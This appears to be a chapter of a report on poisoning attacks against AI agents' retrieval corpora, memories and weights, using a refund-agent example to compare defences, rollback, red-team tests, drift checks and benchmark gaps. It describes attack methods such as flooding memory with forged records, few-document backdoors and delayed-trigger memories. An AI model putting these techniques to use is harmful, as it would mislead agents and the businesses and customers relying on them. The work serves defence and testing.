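RAGSentinel appears stronger, but the two tests differ in the number of planted passages, the models and the attacks. RAGSentinel's test also assumes that the attacker knows the full method but cannot query the encoder. Ruling out encoder access favors the defense, because the default encoder, BGE-M3, is publicly available and an attacker could guess that the shop uses it. Quan and colleagues leave defending against an attacker with encoder access as an open problem.

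When TRIS's attacker paraphrased the five planted passages, an average of 4.97 still reached the top 50 on NQ, and the text filter removed almost none of them. Running the model check on every question halved the attack success rate and raised accuracy from 43 to 61 per cent, but added 16 to 19 seconds to a process that otherwise took about a third of a second. Against an attacker who used the retriever's weights to scramble the opening words, the best combination of checks lowered the attack success rate on NQ from about 74 to 27.8 per cent.

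Bin Munir and colleagues also corrected their comparison with earlier defences after configuring those defences more fairly. In a test of 30 questions, TrustRAG with its optional model check switched on let through slightly fewer adaptive attacks than TRIS, so they withdrew their claim that TRIS did better. In another 30-question test, a better-tuned RobustRAG matched or beat TRIS on HotpotQA. Small differences in published success rates may therefore reflect how carefully researchers configured the rival defences.

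### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea of an honest majority to an agent's memory. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the software works out the reasoning each retrieved memory would lead to and filters out memories whose reasoning differs from the rest. It then saves the detected failures as lessons to guide later actions.

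If nine records of past refunds lead the agent to check the purchase date and a tenth leads it to approve the refund immediately, the tenth stands out even if its wording is harmless, but a detector that reads each record alone could easily miss it.

According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that add only a few entries but fails against FARMA, which floods the memory with forged records that agree with one another. The genuine records then become the outliers, and the system might save a lesson against following them. The paper's defence, SENTINEL, instead labels entries by provenance, tracks how untrusted input spreads, and looks for signs of forged reasoning.

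The check also needs more than one record to compare, so *MemForm* (2026) had to skip it whenever the agent retrieved only one. Torres and colleagues consider A-MemGuard unsuitable for memories that hold plain facts, because such facts don't come with comparable lines of reasoning. A note that reads "90 days", for example, may be too short to analyse this way.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stopped more than 95 per cent of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15 per cent. These figures are second-hand and should be treated with caution, because the survey describes a check before saving, while the other papers describe one after retrieval.

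Removing bad records from memory can also improve an agent's normal work. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system despite the similar name, stores each memory with a verifier's judgement of the past task, a confidence level and any conflicts with other entries. It later uses this information to merge or retire records. It beat the strongest rival memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks. The tests involved no attacker, so they don't show whether the system would recognise planted records.

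### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a customer complains about a promised 90-day refund, staff need to know which document or memory led to the promise. RAGForensics starts from the suspicious answer and uses a language model to identify the retrieved passages responsible for it. *Who Taught the Lie?* presents another method, which scores each passage's responsibility from the retrieval results and the response.

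Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to find the planted answer before anyone complains. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the token's embedding, $x$ the whole text and $y$ that phrase, the influence is

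$$\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\right\rVert_2.$$

The gradient is large when a small change to the token would greatly change how likely the model is to answer. TRACE looks for influential words that recur across several passages, then repeats the measurement with those words as the target. In the shop's poisoned results, "90 days" should stand out.

At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95 to 100 per cent of PoisonedRAG attacks, compared with 85 to 99 per cent for RAGForensics. TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, depending on the model, while RAGForensics took 5 to 17. At a more balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean questions. The false-alarm rate reached 39 per cent on 17 questions whose unpoisoned passages strongly agreed, because genuine agreement looks much like a coordinated attack.

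TRACE also needs the model's weights to calculate the gradients, so it doesn't work with models that a company can use only through an online service. Because it looks for repetition, it would probably miss an attack that plants only one document, such as CorruptRAG.

### Rolling back everything derived from the poison

Deleting the source doesn't remove what the agent has already copied or derived from it. The agent may have saved the 90-day note, used it in three customer chats, summarised those chats together with 37 harmless ones, and written a general rule about generous refunds. Such later copies were common in *MemoryDojo*.

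Provenance makes it possible to find these descendants if every entry lists the entries and documents it came from. Staff start with the set $D_0$, which contains only the poisoned letter, and repeatedly add whatever drew on something already in the set:

$$D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{e:\text{sources}(e)\cap D_i\neq\varnothing\}.$$

They stop when nothing new appears. Here, the set grows to include the note, the three chats, the summary and the rule. The shop can delete the note and the rule, correct or quarantine the three chats, and rebuild the summary from the 37 harmless chats. It must also remove the old versions from search indexes and from any store that other agents share.

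This works only if the shop has kept the original records and the software recorded the sources accurately. If a summary lists only "previous summary" as its source, staff can't separate the harmless parts. Labels can also spread too far. An agent that reads one suspicious email and then works all day in the same session may mark everything it saves as derived from that email, including many entries the email didn't affect.

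Restoring a backup from before the letter arrived is simpler, but it discards every legitimate memory since then. The shop could then replay the later conversations without the letter, although the agent may summarise them differently the second time. Neither method recovers money the agent has already paid out. There are few measured results for this kind of rollback, so it is hard to say how often entries derived from the letter would survive it.

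### Why weights are the hardest to repair

Staff can't delete a fact from the weights as they would delete a note. Nor can an engineer simply subtract the update that the poison caused, because later updates build on it. Two training steps are enough to show this. Let $g_p$ be the gradient for a poisoned document and $g_c$ the gradient for a clean one:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,g_p(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,g_c(\theta_1).$$

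Adding $\eta\,g_p(\theta_0)$ back at the end gives $\theta_0-\eta\,g_c(\theta_1)$. A model never trained on the poisoned document would have weights $\theta_0-\eta\,g_c(\theta_0)$. The two differ because training calculated the clean update from weights that the poison had already changed. Such differences can accumulate over a full training run. Developers also don't normally store every update.

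Unlearning methods, which take less computation than retraining, often train the model further, for example to make the poisoned text less probable. The model may then stop repeating the text but still rely on what it learned from it. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models illustrate this risk. They named the right capitals but failed the guessing game, so an engineer who checked the repair by asking for the capital would have thought it had worked.

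Retraining avoids these problems, but the developer must first find the poison, and missing even a small share can spoil the repair. If an attacker planted 2,500 backdoor documents and a search found 90 per cent of them, 250 would remain, which was enough to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

If the shop rents its model from another company, it probably can't retrain it. For a known false fact, it can put the correct refund policy in every relevant prompt and have ordinary software check the purchase date before any payment. This would contain the 90-day error, though the error would remain in the weights. It would do nothing about a backdoor whose trigger the shop doesn't know.

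## Testing whether a system resists poisoning

A shop that has added filters and a stricter saving policy still has to test whether they work on its own agent. Security teams do this by red teaming, or attacking a system as an adversary would and recording what happens. The Cloud Security Alliance's May 2025 guide, led by Huang, divides tests for knowledge base poisoning into seven groups.

### The seven groups of tests

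| Test group | What the tester changes | What the tester observes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds poisoned examples to a training set, or repeatedly retrains the system on its own output | Changes in decisions, drift between rounds, and whether anything checks the data's source |
| External knowledge | Alters a source the agent reads, makes sources conflict, or sends false data through a connected service | Whether the agent compares the claim with trusted internal knowledge |
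| Internal store | Inserts false entries directly | Effects on decisions, whether monitoring flags the entries, and whether backups and rollback work |
| Learning process | Supplies biased examples, interrupts learning or speeds it up | Erratic or unsafe changes, and whether limits on learning hold |
| Updates | Attempts updates without authorisation | Whether the system rejects them, and whether version control can reverse them |
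| Sharing between agents | Changes an entry in a shared store | How far the change spreads, and whether any agent isolates it |
| Monitoring and recovery | Corrupts the store, or treats training data as poisoned after training has finished | Whether integrity checks notice, and whether staff can restore the earlier state |

For the external knowledge test, the shop could change a return period in a copy of a supplier's product feed and ask the agent about that product. To test the learning process, it could give top ratings to refunds that break its policy. The update tests are closest to ordinary security work, because the tester tries to change the returns policy without permission.

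The internal store test starts with the false entry already in place, so it doesn't measure how easily an outsider could get it there. An agent that almost never saves anything from customers' letters could do badly on this test and still be fairly safe. The guide covers delayed effects separately, in its part on memory, where the tester plants false context and follows it over several interactions, splits a forbidden operation across sessions, or floods the memory to see whether security rules remain in effect.

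The guide gives no sample sizes or pass marks. Suppose 5 per cent of poisoned letters succeed against the shop's agent. A team that sends five letters has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while a team that sends 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing none. The two teams will probably reach opposite conclusions, though both followed the guide. The guide also doesn't cover rating risks or fixing them. A general guide could hardly set one pass mark for every agent, because a false payment matters more than a wrong answer about gift wrapping, so the shop has to choose its own.

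Two well-known classifications cover poisoning but don't measure how often an attack works. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning as category ASI06 in its top ten for agentic applications. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has entries for poisoning training data, retrieval corpora and agents' memories. These categories help a team notice a store it has forgotten to test, and they let different teams report the same attack under the same name. But a supplier can truthfully say that its product "addresses ASI06" even if it has only added a filter that misses most false facts.

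### A worked test of the refund agent

The tester needs a copy of the agent with the same model, memory software, settings and documents, connected to a payment tool that logs refunds without paying them. The copy's memory should also hold a realistic set of genuine records. Sunil and colleagues found that even a few such records made an attack far less successful, so testing with an empty memory could exaggerate the danger.

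The planted falsehood is a refund period of 83 days. An old Christmas page might mention 90 days, but no genuine document mentions 83, so the number works as a marker. The falsehood does no harm as long as it stays in the copy.

1. Record a clean baseline. Ask the agent about refunds and give it a set of ordinary tasks, several times each, because its answers vary. Send some copies a letter with the correct period of 30 days, to see how often the agent makes mistakes without poison.
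2. Plant the falsehood by sending a complaint with an attached letter, through the same channel that customers use. Start each trial from a fresh copy and write a different letter for it.
3. Measure storage once the session has ended and the memory software has finished. Compare the memory with a snapshot from before the letter arrived. Yang and colleagues label what they find as exact, reworded, partial or absent, and the shop could do the same.
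4. Measure retrieval by logging every entry that reaches the model in later sessions. An entry can be retrieved without the harmful part of the claim, as Zang and colleagues point out, so the log has to include the text of each entry.
5. Measure use by asking for a refund on something bought 70 days ago. Record what the agent tells the customer and whether it calls the payment tool.
6. Repeat the request after 1, 10 and 30 sessions of ordinary work, in different words each time.
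7. Check normal performance by repeating the ordinary tasks from the baseline. Add questions about things the agent ought to remember, such as a customer's preference for email. An agent that saves nothing would resist memory poisoning perfectly, but it would also be much less useful.
8. Roll back and retest. Ask staff who haven't seen the letters to find and remove everything that came from them. Then repeat the refund requests and memory questions, and send a new set of letters.

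The last step tests whether staff can diagnose the problem as well as delete an entry. If they blame the model and rewrite its instructions, the false note stays in memory and the system may issue wrong refunds again.

With 300 letters, the results might look like this (invented numbers):

| Stage | Trials that reached it | Trials that passed it | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 300 | 45 | 15% | 11–19% |
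| Retrieved at least once | 45 | 30 | 67% | 52–79% |
| Used at least once | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25–58% |
| End to end | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2–7% |

If the shop repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval for use is wide because only 30 trials reached that stage. The tester can narrow it by putting false notes directly into the memories of a few hundred more copies. These notes should match what the memory software wrote in the main test, because the software may have weakened or sharpened the original claim.

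A wrong refund in a session that retrieved the note doesn't prove that the note caused it. To check, the tester can rerun the session without the note and see whether the refund still goes through. Results can vary by chance, so each version needs several runs. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to deployed agents, estimating how much a retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour. Removing one entry may have no effect if the agent has also retrieved other copies of the claim. *DriftGuard* also cites an attack, MemCollusion, that splits a harmful message into fragments that look innocent individually. The tester should therefore remove related entries together as well as one at a time.

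If a system often retrieves poisoned entries but rarely uses them, another safeguard may be working. In their Stanford course project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to plant credible, high-ranking memories. The victim could look up the true value with a tool, and it often gave the true answer even after retrieving a planted memory. If the shop's agent checks the official policy before every refund, its results may look similar. The tester should then switch off the policy lookup and repeat the test, since the stored note could still do damage when the lookup is unavailable.

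### Attacks that wait

Delayed sessions matter because poison can stay inactive for a long time. A University of Regina researcher describes, in an article republished by the technology site Stuff, simulating 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory alongside Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. The attacks were of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks that examined one step at a time, and their effects showed only in later interactions.

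The agent's behaviour also sometimes looked worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack succeeded. A tester who checked the refund agent after one session and again after ten might see an odd answer, then a normal one, and conclude that the poison had faded. It is safer to decide in advance how many sessions to run and to report the results from all of them.

The article doesn't give success rates for the four kinds of attack or say how many the single-step checks missed. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, says the study appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*. The report notes that the researchers constructed the attacks, so the results don't show how common such attacks are in practice. It recommends testing the write, the agent's answers and its later tool use as one sequence, because a test that stops when it finds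 suspicious content will miss a delayed activation.

*ASEval* (2026) takes a similar approach to agent security in general. Each test case is a complete task for the agent, and the verdict depends on the record of the whole run. For the refund agent, this means keeping the log of every session between the letter and the last refund request, including those on unrelated subjects.

The follow-up questions also need to vary. *DriftGuard* mentions Trojan Hippo, an attack whose planted memories become active only when the conversation turns to a sensitive topic. A tester who asked only about refund periods would never trigger a memory that is activated by questions about bank details.

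### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop tightens its saving policy, sends 300 new letters and sees no false refunds. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Statisticians usually take the upper limit to be the value of $p$ at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05, \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

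The shop can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For any run of more than about 30 clean trials, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. With only 20 clean trials, the limit is 14 per cent, and the shop would need roughly 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

Whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on what the agent can do and how often an attacker can try. At that rate, someone who sends 100 letters has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The shop could accept that if the result is one wrong refund of £20, but not if the agent could empty an account.

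### Trials that are not independent

The calculation fails if the 300 trials are really 30 letters with ten questions about each. If a letter's ten results always agree, the tester has only 30 separate results, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of trials, $m$ is the number of questions per letter and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same letter. With $n=300$, $m=10$ and $\rho=0.5$, the effective number is about 55 and the limit rises to roughly 5 per cent.

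The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no successes, because every result is the same. A cautious tester therefore counts each letter as one trial, which succeeds if any of its follow-up questions leads to a false refund. Such clustering is realistic, since successful attacks in *MemoryDojo* tended to come from the same runs.

Letters can also be too similar without being identical. If one language model wrote all 300 from a single template, a filter might block them all for the same reason, and the shop would learn little about how it handles a letter in another style. The shop could use several writers, including people, and report the results for each writer.

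### Mistakes by language-model judges

Most of the memory benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Let $s$ be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge will on average report

$$q=sp+f(1-p).$$

Suppose $p$ is 1 per cent, $s$ is 90 per cent and $f$ is 2 per cent. The judge reports 2.9 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the successes it counts are mistakes. If people label enough of the same cases to estimate $s$ and $f$, the tester can correct the figure:

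$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Missing a successful attack is a more dangerous error than reporting a false one, because it makes a vulnerable agent look safe. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks and reports none in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be about 2 per cent.

The judge in *MemSecBench* agreed with human annotators 91 per cent of the time, which was accurate enough to show that roughly half of the attacks succeeded. It would be too imprecise to measure an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time, because even a small share of false alarms would outnumber the real failures.

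The refund test can avoid most of this problem, because staff can check the payment tool's log to see whether the agent approved the refund on day 70, without having to interpret any wording. A judge is more useful for finding reworded claims, such as a memory that gives the period as "nearly three months", which a search for "83" would miss. With only 300 letters, staff could also read all the answers.

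### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

Real attackers change their wording when an attempt fails, so a test that reuses the same poisoned text measures resistance only to that text. The result is even less meaningful if the developers have used that text to tune a filter.

Testers can include an attacker who adapts, as *MemoryDojo* does with its optimised attack, which tripled the poison's reach with one memory system. Yang and colleagues gave a model a fixed budget for revising the poison, then selected the version that affected the most practice tasks without pushing the agent's normal work below a minimum standard. The minimum matters because an attack that visibly breaks the agent would be easy to notice.

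The shop could do the same with two copies of its agent. The attacker practises on one copy, with access to its memory logs, and the tester tries the finished letters on the other. The report should state how many drafts the attacker was allowed, because "no successes after 500 drafts" is much stronger evidence than "no successes after five". A skilled human attacker with more time might still succeed.

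Test results also go out of date. Microsoft found that attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories had changed in effectiveness as the products began storing memories differently and gained new protections. The shop should repeat the test whenever its supplier updates the model or the memory software.

### Testing for drift

An agent can degrade by learning from its own chats or from customers' ratings, even if nobody plants a poisoned document. To detect this, the tester has to compare the system with an earlier version of itself, using the same questions for both.

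The shop might write 400 questions with known answers. Some should cover common rules and others rare ones, such as returns of opened headphones, because repeated retraining tends to erase rare knowledge first. The set should also include requests the agent ought to refuse, and tasks that depend on a fact without asking for it, such as deciding whether to approve a refund on day 70. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can state a fact and still fail to use it. The shop must keep the questions out of the training data and run them on a temporary copy of the agent, so that the original doesn't save them.

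The reference is a frozen copy of the system from the day the shop approved it, including its weights, memory, prompt, settings and anything else that affects its behaviour. The tester runs it alongside each new version. If both do worse than before, the cause is probably in the test, such as a different judge or a changed search tool. A shop that rents its model can freeze it only if the supplier keeps the old version available.

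After each cycle of retraining, or after a fixed number of tasks for an agent that learns from experience, the tester compares the two versions question by question. Suppose 24 questions have changed from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, with the other 368 unchanged. The system now gets 16 fewer questions right, a drop in accuracy of 4 percentage points. If there were no real drift, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

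That looks convincing for one comparison, but a shop that retrains every month will make many. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5 per cent threshold for each, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 to correct for this gives 0.25 per cent, and the 24-to-8 split doesn't meet that stricter threshold. It would be sensible to repeat the test with new questions before undoing a month of learning.

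Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. A loss of two correct answers per cycle is too small to notice, but after 20 cycles it adds up to 40, or 10 percentage points, compared with the frozen reference. The tester should also report each group of questions separately, because gains in some groups can hide losses in others.

The test set has to be large enough to detect rare failures. An agent that mishandles 10 per cent of requests would pass a ten-question test about a third of the time. When the shop makes a genuine change, such as shortening its refund period to 14 days, it should update the answer key and leave the affected questions out of the comparison with the frozen version, which will now get them wrong.

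For agents whose weights stay the same, a version without memory is a useful second reference. If the agent does worse with its memory than without it, the memory is the likely cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to study how harmless memories from earlier tasks affect an agent's safety on later, unrelated ones. It also reports that a monitor could detect much of this risk from what the agent had retrieved, before the agent wrote an answer. A shop could log the entries its agent retrieves during its drift test and look for those that new failures have in common.

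### What the main benchmarks leave out

Published benchmarks provide ready-made attacks for testers, but each covers only part of the problem. In addition to the three already mentioned, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide 1,227 hand-checked cases in MemPoison, a benchmark unrelated to the attack of the same name. They show that filters applied when an agent saves an entry can admit records that become harmful only later, when the agent retrieves them together or encounters a trigger.

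| Benchmark | What it tests well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MPBench | Six kinds of attack on different ways of writing to memory | Memory shared between users, long delays, and any model but one |
| MemSecBench | Harm from stored content across 24 combinations of agent, memory and model, and clean-up afterwards | Getting the agent to read the content in the first place |
| MemPoison | Entries that become harmful in combination or after a trigger | A comparison of different memory systems |
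| MemoryDojo | Five memory systems over as many as 59 later tasks | Clean-up, and poison that arrives in several pieces |

All four test only memory, so an agent could do well on them even if its weights contained a backdoor or its document corpus contained false pages.

*MemoryDojo* may also understate how fast poison spreads in some products. When a session ends, the benchmark gives the memory system a record of the task without the memories the agent retrieved for it, so old entries aren't automatically copied into new ones. A product that summarises its whole context window, including retrieved memories, lacks this protection and might make a new copy of the false refund period every time it retrieves the old one.

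*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, which introduced MPBench, assumes that attackers can't send messages as the user, and *MemoryDojo* assumes that they can't change what the user asks. Both benchmarks therefore exclude the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found. The shop can easily test for this attack by building such a link for a copy of its assistant, clicking it and checking memory for a new entry.
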